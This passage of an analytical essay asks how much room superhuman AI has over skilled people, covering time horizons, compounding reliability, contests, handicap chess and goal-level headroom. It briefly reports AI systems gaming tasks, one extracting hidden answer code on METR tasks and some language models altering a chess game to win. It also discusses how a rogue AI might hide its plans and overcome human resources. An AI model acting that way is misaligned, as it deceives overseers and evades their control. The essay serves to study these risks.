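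Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length can't show whether the failure rate is falling, constant or even rising if the tasks also vary in difficulty.

Running each task twice can help show whether a system's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. Suppose a system completes half of all two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every one, both runs will succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of them and never the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a result between these extremes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

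Zhao re-examined METR's data using repeated runs and found no clear evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For five leading systems in the older data, the estimates point to a rising rate. In the newer data, that result disappears for tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated. The analysis also assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one continued. Checking this would require testing the same task at several lengths.

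*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a minute of human time represents a fixed number of steps. It estimates how hard 228 METR tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steeply for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

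The argument that small gains multiply over many steps is weaker when tasks vary in difficulty, because an average success rate per step can be misleading. Suppose a worker does 100-step tasks, and each step has a 98% chance of success in half of the tasks and always succeeds in the other half. The average is 99% per step, but the worker completes 57% of the tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% success rate. Only the harder half leaves room for improvement. And when a system always fails a task, as GPT-5 did on a third of those in METR's example, the likely cause is a missing ability rather than bad luck with one of many small steps.

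Repairing mistakes also makes a long task more likely to succeed. If a worker fails on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, lowers that chance.

People may be better than AI systems at recovering from mistakes. In the human results that Ord examined, METR's paid professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant, 12 hours would be eight half-lives and they would succeed only 0.4% of the time. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for four half-lives.) Their higher success rate might come from recovering from mistakes, or from mixing the results of stronger and weaker professionals.

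These results also bear on premise 2. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, so perfect work should pass nearly every time, but skilled people failed most of the longest ones. That suggests long tasks leave a lot of room to do better than skilled people do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because METR says the professionals had much less background knowledge of each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Some may also have given up on tasks they could have finished with more time or a colleague's help.

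### What newer horizons add

METR's estimates have since reached the limit of what its older tasks can measure. After adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. A system that cheats may complete a long task without being able to carry out the steps.

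METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The systems still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

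Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures exaggerate what AI can do at work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, reliability gains on tidy tasks don't fully carry over to messy ones, which may include steps that a test leaves out, such as finding out what a colleague really wanted.

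The newer horizons are also of little use for judging very high reliability, which many practical tasks require. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord compared two curves that fit the existing data about equally well and found that one implied a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other.

### Ceilings multiply too

A sceptic could reply that the same arithmetic also limits the best possible performance. If chance limits success on each of 100 steps to 99.5%, however skilled the worker, nobody can complete the whole task more than about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). An AI system that reached this limit would still do much better than people with a 99% success rate per step, who would complete the task about 37% of the time.

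If people succeed at each step of an n-step task with probability p, and the highest achievable probability is c, the best possible worker completes the whole task (c/p)ⁿ times as often as people do. When p is 0.99, c is 0.995 and the task has 100 steps, that is about 1.65 times as often. When p equals c, the ratio is 1, however many steps there are. For example, a careful player draws all 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and a superintelligent player can do no better.

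The compound-task reply therefore requires small but real headroom on each step. That headroom may be too small to measure. To tell a 99% success rate from a 99.5% one with any confidence, a researcher needs results from thousands of steps, and few employers keep such records. The success rate for whole projects is easier to observe. But if skilled teams complete only 40% of their 100-step projects, either some steps have headroom or chance causes most of the failures, and researchers can't tell which from the project record alone.

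People can also make a long task more reliable without getting better at the individual steps. If a worker can check each step and repeat it once after a failure, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.99%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 99%. The worker has to redo only about one step in a hundred. Programmers run automatic tests, pilots read checklists aloud, and accountants check that two sets of figures agree. A sceptic can therefore argue that people have already found ways to make important long tasks dependable, and that these tasks leave much less room for improvement than the success rate of unchecked steps suggests.

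This is a good reply where mistakes are easy to detect and undo. It is less convincing where a step can only be tested at the end, as with a bridge design or a drug that turns out to be unsafe after years of development. A second attempt also helps less if it repeats the first one's mistake. A proofreader who doesn't know how to spell a word will probably miss the error on a second reading too.

A team can also repeat the whole project until it succeeds. With a 37% chance of success each time, it will need 2.7 attempts on average. That may be fine for baking a difficult cake, but few governments would pay to build a space station nearly three times.

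Checking also takes time, so a faster worker has an advantage even on steps where it is no more accurate. If an AI system works a hundred times faster than a person, it could check each step ten times and still finish first. People could in principle reach the same reliability, but they might never have the time or money.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Speed has limits of its own in a long task. Suppose a project takes one year, that thinking takes up a fraction f of that time, and that an AI system thinks s times faster. The thinking now takes f/s of a year and everything else still takes 1 − f, so the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

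1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If growing cells in a laboratory takes up half of a project's year, even instant thinking can't make the project more than twice as fast. The same calculation applies, with f = 1/3, to Narayanan's point that software engineers spend only about a third of their time on code. *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that an assembly-line worker can't go faster than the line, and a customer support agent can't finish a conversation before the customer does.

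Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed an idea from economics and proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much one more unit of intelligence would add. A farm with plenty of labour but little land gains almost nothing from another worker. Similarly, when intelligence becomes plentiful, other factors will limit progress. He suggests the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the chaos of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

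Despite these limits, Amodei suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up from faster thinking alone would require thinking to take up at least 90% of the time, which is hard to believe of a science that depends on slow experiments. But Amodei also expects AI to design better experiments, run many of them at once and invent new laboratory methods, which would shorten the rest of the work too. In the example of the laboratory year, if better choices also halved the six months of growing cells, the project could be four times as fast instead of twice.

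The size of this effect is uncertain even in AI research. Computing hardware limits how many experiments researchers can run, and *Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open whether a superintelligent system would make the work three times faster or a thousand times faster. A threefold speedup would be possible if thinking took up two-thirds of the time and became almost instant. A thousandfold speedup would require thinking to take up 99.9% of the time, or human researchers to be running a huge number of experiments that a better mind would know to skip.

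## Contests, where being better than the opponent is what counts

In *strategic domains*, the result of an action depends on what other agents choose to do. A lawyer in court or a candidate in an election needs an opponent to do worse, whereas a company can develop a drug without anyone else doing badly. A tiny improvement can therefore matter a great deal in a strategic domain. A sprinter who runs 100 metres in 9.80 seconds is only about 0.1% faster than one who takes 9.81, but he wins the race. His reward depends on his time relative to the other runner's, so it doesn't shrink as both approach the fastest time a human body allows. Someone who disagrees with the sceptic can thus accept that skilled people are near the limit of possible performance and still expect a slightly better AI system to beat those people.

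### When the opponent makes no mistakes

Tic-tac-toe is a contest too, which complicates this reply. Extra skill wins only if the opponent makes mistakes, so a contest leaves room for superhuman skill only if skilled people play imperfectly.

In some contests, people can play perfectly with simple tools. Anyone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die (1 or 2 for rock, 3 or 4 for paper, 5 or 6 for scissors) will win about as often as they lose, whoever the opponent is. Without the die, most people fall into patterns that a good program can exploit. Secret codes are a more practical example. If a spy encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, keeps the key secret and never uses it again, even a superintelligent codebreaker can't work out the text from the encrypted version.

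In chess, even world champions make mistakes. The strongest programs mostly draw with each other, and some players suspect these programs could already draw against a perfect opponent. If so, a better program would gain almost nothing against them, although it could still beat any human.

Wars, elections and markets offer far more options than chess, and nobody knows what perfect play would look like in them. People almost certainly fall short of it, but we can't infer from that how often a more intelligent opponent would win.

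### Winning more of a fixed prize

Grace includes competitive tasks among those that probably have a lot of headroom. More skill stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps competing and winning back what they lost. But Grace cautions that if the prize is fixed, better play changes only who gets it.

Suppose two supermarkets each have half of a town's 100,000 shoppers. One starts using an AI system to design its advertisements and attracts 10,000 shoppers from the other, which then buys the same system and wins them back. Both supermarkets now pay for AI, and each has as many shoppers as before. In Grace's sketch of a world with little headroom, brilliant virtual prosecutors similarly face brilliant virtual defence lawyers, and people soon learn to resist much better advertisements.

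Whether such a contest has headroom therefore depends on whether we measure how often an AI system can win or how much it can win. It may be able to beat people nearly every time, but it can't win more than the whole prize, which some person was already getting.

AI may only need to beat people in contests to be dangerous. If it won control of an army, it would be a threat even if the army grew no larger. Whether the prize is fixed matters much more for predictions of economic growth, because superhuman AI could make some lawyers, advertisers and traders rich at the expense of others while adding little to what the economy produces. But few real prizes are completely fixed. Competition to sell a medicine may lead two companies to improve it, while a war between two countries over a city may destroy it.

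### How a one-point edge wins a match

Small advantages can decide a contest if it has enough rounds. Suppose two players start with 50 coins each. The loser of each round gives the winner one coin, and they play until one of them runs out. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins the match 88% of the time. With a 55% chance per round, the better player almost always wins.

To see why, let p be the better player's chance of winning a round, q = 1 − p the other player's chance, and k the number of coins each has at the start. The better player wins the match by winning k more rounds than they lose. Take any sequence of rounds in which this happens, and turn every win into a loss and every loss into a win. The result is a sequence in which the other player wins the match. The first sequence is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as the second, and the same is true of every such pair. The better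 player's chance of winning the match is therefore

1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵏ)

| Coins each player starts with | Match wins at 51% per round | Match wins at 55% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% |
| 50 | 88% | 99.996% |
| 100 | 98% | more than 99.9999% |

Drawn rounds only make the match longer, because no coin changes hands. If two careful players used tic-tac-toe to decide each round, every round would be a draw and the match would never end.

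The better player also needs time. With 50 coins each and a 51% chance per round, the match lasts about 1,900 rounds on average. After 200 rounds, the better player will have gained only four coins on average, while luck will typically have moved that player's total by about 14 either way. If the opponent copies the better player's method at that point, the advantage will have made little difference.

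The weaker player would do better to bet everything at once. If both players bet all 50 of their coins on a single round, the better one wins only 51% of the time. The calculation therefore applies much better to a trading firm that makes thousands of small bets than to a country that fights one major war in a generation.

### Gwern on small advantages

The writer Gwern makes a similar argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which answers an argument related to the tic-tac-toe analogy. Some critics of AI risk point out that many problems, such as planning the shortest route, become enormously harder as they grow. They conclude that even a much better machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, that this would bring only slightly greater rewards, and that the difference would matter little in the long run. Gwern disputes every step, but only the last two concern contests.

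One of Gwern's examples is a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its planning. Such companies often keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. Suppose one has revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by almost a third, from £3 million to £3.97 million. Alternatively, it can lower its prices by nearly 1% without reducing its profit, and take customers from rivals that can't afford to do the same, even if its parcels arrive no sooner than before.

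Gwern also compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 rating of Komodo, which Gwern considered probably the top-rated program in 2016. By the Elo formula, Komodo would score about 94% in single games. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

The arithmetic is right, but Komodo's advantage was already large. In a five-game match without draws, a player with a 51% chance per game would win the match only about 52% of the time. The shipping example better shows that a small advantage can be valuable, though how valuable depends partly on how long rivals take to copy the new planning system. If they can buy the same software a month later, prices will fall and most of the benefit will go to customers.

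Gwern thinks advantages can also build up over a lifetime. Any one decision may depend mostly on luck, but luck tends to average out over many decisions, while a consistent advantage does not. This matters in a contest only if the person survives early bad luck and keeps the advantage, as the player with 50 coins does.

### How far can skill make up for fewer resources?

People often argue that an AI system trying to take power would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. The coin game can include this. If the better player starts with a coins and the other with b, the better player's chance of winning the match is

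(1 − (q/p)ᵃ) / (1 − (q/p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ)

A player with a 51% chance of winning each round has an even chance of winning the match with 17 coins against 83. With 10 coins against 90, the chance is 34%, compared with 10% for a player with no advantage in skill. A small advantage in skill can therefore make up for a nearly fivefold disadvantage in resources.

But the coins in this game don't help anyone win a round, whereas in a war the larger army usually also has a better chance in each battle. Chess is closer to war, since extra pieces help on every move, and it allows handicaps, which players call "odds". In a game at queen odds, the stronger player starts without a queen.

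In *When Do Brains Beat Brawn in Chess?*, titotal tried several handicaps besides the queen. titotal estimated their official rating at about 1,100, compared with about 3,550 for Stockfish 14. The values in the table are the pieces' traditional point values.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Nominal value | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 points | nine wins in ten games |
| Two bishops | 6 points | wins in about half the games |
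| Rook | 5 points | a first draw after about 20 games and a first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | 3 points | losses in every game |

titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the players start with 39 points against 30. If they exchange all their bishops and knights, 27 points remain against 18, so the human's material advantage grows from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The method worked less well at rook odds, because a rook usually starts the game shut in a corner and Stockfish could win back material before the extra one became useful.

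Extra material is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to master strength. For an average eight-year-old, it makes up for perhaps 50, because both players will probably lose several pieces by accident anyway. The value of humanity's advantage in resources would likewise depend on how well people used it.

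### What happened when a program trained for the handicap

LeelaQueenOdds, the program trained to play without a queen, is one of several handicap versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Most of the results below come from the project's own reports, several of them written by Kaufman, who helps run these versions.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds whose results differed mostly because of how the network was trained. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat a version of Leela with an ordinary network. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost to a network trained for handicap games. In the games where the human had three minutes plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 4.5 points out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10.

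Some of the world's best players then did worse than Liang. Kaufman reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 at knight odds under the same time limit. He also reports, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

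More thinking time helps people a great deal. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds when he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, says he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long given chess programs trouble. Near the end, he accepted draws while ahead in material because he only needed to protect his lead.

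But Leela has also done well in slow games with a larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against 17 strong players with an average rating of 2,166. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is what a player rated about 2,320 would expect without a handicap. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had performed at about 2,910 with the same rook missing. Giving the humans more time therefore lowered Leela's performance by roughly 600 points.

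The largest of these handicaps was in a blitz challenge in March 2026, when Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, with a total score of 20–14.

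The public records of these programs probably make them look somewhat better than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder handicap once they win consistently, while those who lose keep trying. People may also copy Leela's speed and play worse as a result. The first problem is smaller in the organised matches, and prize money gave the players in Jerusalem a reason to take their time.

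Without a queen, even a perfect player would lose to a perfect opponent. Leela wins these games because people make mistakes, and it makes mistakes more likely by keeping the position complicated. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat it at rook odds, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Those players were close to perfect by that measure, but their few mistakes were enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook and then the game.

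Stockfish assumes its opponent will reply well, and it wasn't trained on games that start without a queen. Leela's handicap training changed both, so one reviewer of titotal's experiment couldn't tell which mattered more. The best possible play would be stronger than Leela's, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why real conflicts differ from chess

titotal argued that an early conflict with a rogue AI system could resemble queen odds, with much greater intelligence on one side and much greater resources on the other. The later matches weaken the comforting part of that comparison, since a player at titotal's level would now have little chance at queen odds. But they don't tell us how large an advantage people would need outside chess. An extra queen isn't equivalent to any particular number of soldiers, computers or power stations.

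Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that small errors usually do less damage in the real world than in chess. Moving a rook one square too far can immediately lose a winning game, but a supply convoy that stops a mile from the planned place is usually still useful. Practical plans need a margin for error, and people with more resources can allow a larger one. When most mistakes do little damage, a more skilled opponent has to exploit many of them, which takes time, as in the coin game.

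In some areas, a single mistake can do more damage. One overlooked flaw in a bank's software can let an attacker take control of the whole system, and the attacker can try thousands of times, with failed attempts that may have almost no consequences. An AI system with a small advantage could do very well there. It would have more trouble in a war in which the other side could destroy its computers after the first failure.

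Chess also has no hidden information, while real opponents keep secrets. titotal thinks secrecy favours the more intelligent side, as do new technology, betrayal and the greater number of possible strategies. An AI system that couldn't win an open conflict might conceal its plans until it could. People would then benefit less from their larger resources, because they wouldn't know they needed to use them.

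But secrets can also protect the less intelligent side. If a navy chooses its submarines' routes by rolling dice, even a brilliant opponent can't predict them by reasoning alone. The opponent needs spies or sensors, and getting those takes resources. Intelligence helps the opponent interpret evidence and decide where to look for more, but not work out facts that have left no trace.

One commenter suggested real-time strategy games such as StarCraft as a closer comparison. Players can't see the whole map, they act at the same time, and a slightly misplaced unit rarely decides the game. Programs have done very well at StarCraft too, partly because they can carry out many precise actions quickly. The commenter proposed limiting a program to fewer actions than a human takes, to separate better strategy from speed. In the persuasion experiments, a similar limit, slowing the AI to the debaters'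 pace, eliminated its lead.

### Does intelligence bring people power?

If greater intelligence reliably won real contests, we might expect the most intelligent people to hold most of the power. Grace doubts that they do. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. On a $50,000 salary, that would be an extra 12 to 37%, which is useful but less than many people gain by inheriting a house.

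She also notes that elected representatives seem to be only slightly more intelligent than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores, isn't very influential. Many people who become rich and famous through mental ability, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying it rather than by using it to make better decisions.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a general reason to expect modest returns to greater skill in a 2022 essay, *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*. "3-dimensional chess" refers to elaborate schemes that depend on seeing many moves ahead. They argue that better information processing helps less with longer-term plans, because uncertainty grows until sophisticated predictions are hardly better than simple ones. They think AI will help most with shorter tasks, and that people can use AI tools for those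 themselves.

This is a good objection to stories in which an AI system foresees every human response years in advance, but it has less force against an AI system that wins many short contests. The player with a 51% chance in the coin game can become almost certain to win the match without planning or predicting beyond the next round. In practice, someone still has to choose which contests to enter and turn the winnings into power. Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that these choices require the kind of long-range judgment they expect to improve least.

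The evidence about income and politics may also be a poor guide to superhuman AI because people differ so little in intelligence. In a basketball league where every player is between 1.98 and 2.02 metres tall, height will hardly affect who scores most, but a player three metres tall would still have an advantage. Gwern thinks the range of human intelligence is similarly narrow in absolute terms. For example, most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Gwern argues that even such small differences have a large influence on who becomes rich, does leading research or succeeds in politics.

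Grace anticipated the claim that the range of human skill is narrow, and she disagrees with it. She estimates that about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst human chess players, while amateur play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points above random play. If the human range is wide in other skills too, and the most skilled people still don't dominate, that strengthens the evidence against intelligence giving a large advantage.

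Gwern and Grace are partly measuring different things, so both could be right. A small difference in memory or speed might produce a very large difference in chess results after years of practice. But skill at chess helps little in an election, and nobody has an equivalent of the chess rating for skill at gaining power. Without one, we can't tell whether the most intelligent people are only slightly better at gaining power than everyone else, or much better but held back by luck and a lack of resources. A career may also include only a few important contests, such as an election or a promotion, too few for a modest advantage to show reliably.

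Another reply is that powerful people don't need to be unusually intelligent, because they can hire people who are. A president employs economists, generals and lawyers, and a billionaire can pay someone to choose investments. Comparing leaders' IQs with the average therefore misses much of the intelligence that helps keep them in power. A better test would compare organisations with similar resources but different levels of talent. If the more talented ones regularly won, that would be evidence that intelligence matters in contests, even if their leaders were of ordinary intelligence.

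Hiring talented people doesn't always make a dramatic difference either. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI system that developers could copy a hundred thousand times would differ from a single brilliant hire because it could replace much of the workforce.

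The point about hiring also partly supports the sceptic, because the economists and generals usually go on working for the president even if they are more intelligent. Employers control salaries, promotions and access to information, and most employees depend on the same laws as everyone else. Grace thinks AI systems might be in an even weaker position, since they may have no wages, property or legal rights, and the profits from their work may go to their owners. In that case, superhuman skill could decide which company or country wins a contest without giving the AI system any power. But no employer has yet managed a hundred thousand copies of an employee who is better than people at most kinds of mental work, so the human evidence is a poor guide to how long that would last.

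## When a perfected task serves an unmet goal

The replies about long tasks and contests start from the sceptic's list of tasks and concern how much a small improvement at each is worth. But people do most tasks to achieve something else, and an agent that wants the result may get it in a way that makes the task unnecessary. If that happens often, performance on familiar tasks is a poor guide to what an agent can achieve in the world, and premise 3 is false.

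### Fixing the method or fixing the goal

*Task-level headroom* is how much workers can still improve using the same method, and *goal-level headroom* is how much they can still improve using any method that serves the goal. For example, a candle-maker's task is to make candles, and the customer's goal is to see after dark. A candle-maker who makes perfect candles has no task-level headroom left, but an electric lamp would still serve the customer's goal better.

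Let h be the result that skilled people get now, measured by how well it serves the goal. Let C(m) be the best result anyone could get with method m, and let m₀ be the present method. Then

task-level headroom = C(m₀) − h

goal-level headroom = (highest C(m) for any method m) − h

The present method is one of the candidates, so the highest C(m) can't be lower than C(m₀). Goal-level headroom is therefore at least as large as task-level headroom.

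This holds only if both lines use the goal as the score. Suppose a guild marks candles out of ten for straightness and its best members get six. They could still gain four points, but a straighter candle may give no more light, so those points can't be compared with the light from a better lamp.

### Candles and the cost of light

In 1996, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much work people at different times had to do for the same amount of light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he took some of the measurements himself. He burned 9 kg of wood beside a light meter, and the fire lasted three hours. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the wood.

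His estimates are in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so 1,000 lumen-hours is about 77 hours of light from one candle, or a little under an hour from a typical modern bulb. The figures in the middle column below come from HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, and the right-hand column is 1,000 divided by each figure.

| Period | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Lumen-hours from one hour of work |
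|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic | 58 | 17 |
| 1800 | 5.4 | 185 |
| 1900 | 0.22 | 4,500 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 | 8.3 million |

At the rate for 1800, someone who spent a 60-hour week making candles could burn one for two hours and 20 minutes every evening of the year. If a perfect candle-maker could have produced the same candles with a tenth less work, an hour of work would have bought 206 lumen-hours instead of 185. On that assumption, ordinary candle-makers had reached 90% of what candles allowed, and a sceptic in 1800 could fairly have called the task nearly saturated. Yet an hour of work in 1800 bought only about 0.002% of the light it bought in 1992.

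The saving of a tenth is a made-up figure, and real candles improved by more than that. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that British candles gave 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy in 1700 and 80 in 1900, nearly three times as much. The average for all British lighting rose from 30 in 1700 to 25,000 in 2000, an increase of more than 800 times. Each source of light improved, but switching from one source to another made a larger difference.

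Candles improved partly because of new waxes and wicks, and whether a candle made of a different wax counts as the same method is partly a matter of choice. A narrower definition of the method leaves less room to improve at the task itself. Anyone who calls a task saturated therefore needs to specify what the worker may change.

The potential of a new method can also be hard to recognise at first. In 1800, gas lighting gave 68 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, less than candles would give a century later. By 1950, gas gave 880. Someone carefully comparing gas with candles in 1800 would have missed most of what gas could do.

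Better lighting methods explain only part of the fall in the labour needed for light. From 1800 to 1992, the work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours fell by a factor of about 45,000. The compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 gave about 680 times as much light per watt as a candle made from whale oil. The remaining factor of very roughly 70 came from cheaper energy and from wages that bought more of almost everything. A candle-maker who never changed methods would have shared in some of this remaining gain. Even so, the 680-fold gain is very large compared with the improvement in candles.

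Nordhaus himself was interested in how economists measure inflation. The BBC article illustrates his problem with the journey from Lisbon to Luanda, which may have taken the first Portuguese explorers months, and later took days by steamship and hours by plane. An economist who tracks only the price of a ship ticket will miss this improvement. Someone who judges headroom only by how well people sail can miss it too.

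### Logical games and real-world games

*Logical game*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws a similar distinction for games. A logical game has only the mathematical structure of the ordinary game. In logical chess, the universe consists of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or move the pieces while they aren't looking. The proof that nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe applies to logical tic-tac-toe. The LessWrong user's universe of toy blocks was closed in the same way, since nothing existed outside the room.

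Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all of the best strategies, and if its known workings don't let us easily rule out events or show that a goal is unreachable. Logical chess meets only the first condition. It has far too many lines of play for anyone to search, but its rules allow some firm conclusions. A bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, and a player with only a king can't give checkmate. He therefore doesn't count logical chess as rich, but he does count real-world chess.

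He and other contributors to Arbital, an online reference work, claimed more broadly that nearly every practical problem is like real-world chess. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further ways to win a game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, offering to let them win later games, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The last is to get whatever the victory was supposed to bring in an entirely different way. For example, a player who needs the prize money might earn it faster by teaching.

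The argument for the claim is that most things in the real world affect many others. Even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. But Arbital concedes that nobody could use this pull, because nobody could isolate an effect to control. The number of connections therefore doesn't show that a better method exists, since someone also has to find a connection strong enough to use.

Arbital's precise version of the claim is milder than the title. It puts the chance that people can't foresee the strategies open to a superintelligence at one in three or higher, unless the system's options are extremely limited, such as when it can only report which mathematical statements have a proof.

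A surprising strategy isn't always a more skilful one. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI system could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people have trouble exploring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs competed at a version of tic-tac-toe that required five in a row on an infinitely large board. One program came from an evolutionary method, which varies programs and keeps the ones that win. It learned to open with a move absurdly far from the others. Opposing programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

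In a related result from 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a chess program, and some of the models altered the game instead of outplaying the program.

Such cases show that a contest can have more ways to win than its organisers intended, and that goal-level headroom depends on whose goal we mean. The distant move was very effective for winning games, but it was no use to anyone who wanted a program that played well.

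### Cooling a house in the tenth century

*Strong uncontainability* extends the point beyond games with a thought experiment. Suppose someone asked a person from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. The person could make sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but couldn't suggest air conditioning. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the air inside. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature, or how electricity can drive a compressor, wouldn't expect the machine to work even after studying a complete blueprint.

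Tenth-century builders may already have been making nearly the best possible use of shade, thick walls and running water. A sceptic who concluded that houses could hardly get cooler would still have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake by studying existing houses, because the missing facts were about gases and electricity.

People in the twentieth century had much the same brains as people in the tenth. *Strong uncontainability* uses this to suggest that a gap in actual ability would produce even greater surprises. A sceptic can reply that air conditioning came from a thousand years of accumulated knowledge rather than from cleverer people.

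### Goals that nobody can reach yet

Critics of Grace's list argue that if all of humanity together can't reach a goal, such as preventing all diseases, then a system that reliably reaches it must have found a new method, almost by definition. Companies and governments will want AI systems that can reach such goals, so the critics expect developers to keep building systems that look for unfamiliar methods.

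Some goals, though, are out of reach only because the work is slow or expensive. An archive with 50 million handwritten letters may never have a full transcript, but a fast program could produce one by doing exactly what a patient clerk does. We also can't conclude from the argument that every unmet goal is achievable. No amount of intelligence would let someone build a machine that runs forever without fuel.

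A commenter on Grace's list said that the headroom argument is close to the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the mistaken assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Machines also make goods cheaper, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. Similarly, the sceptic may treat the list of tasks as fixed. A list written in 1800 wouldn't have included lighting a football stadium, because nobody could have afforded to do it with candles.

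The commenter didn't develop the comparison. It is only partly accurate, because the fallacy is about how much work there is and the tic-tac-toe analogy is about how well anyone can do it. New tasks can become saturated too. People learned to light stadiums well enough for football within decades, so a superhuman lighting engineer would now add little to the game.

### Methods that took whole societies

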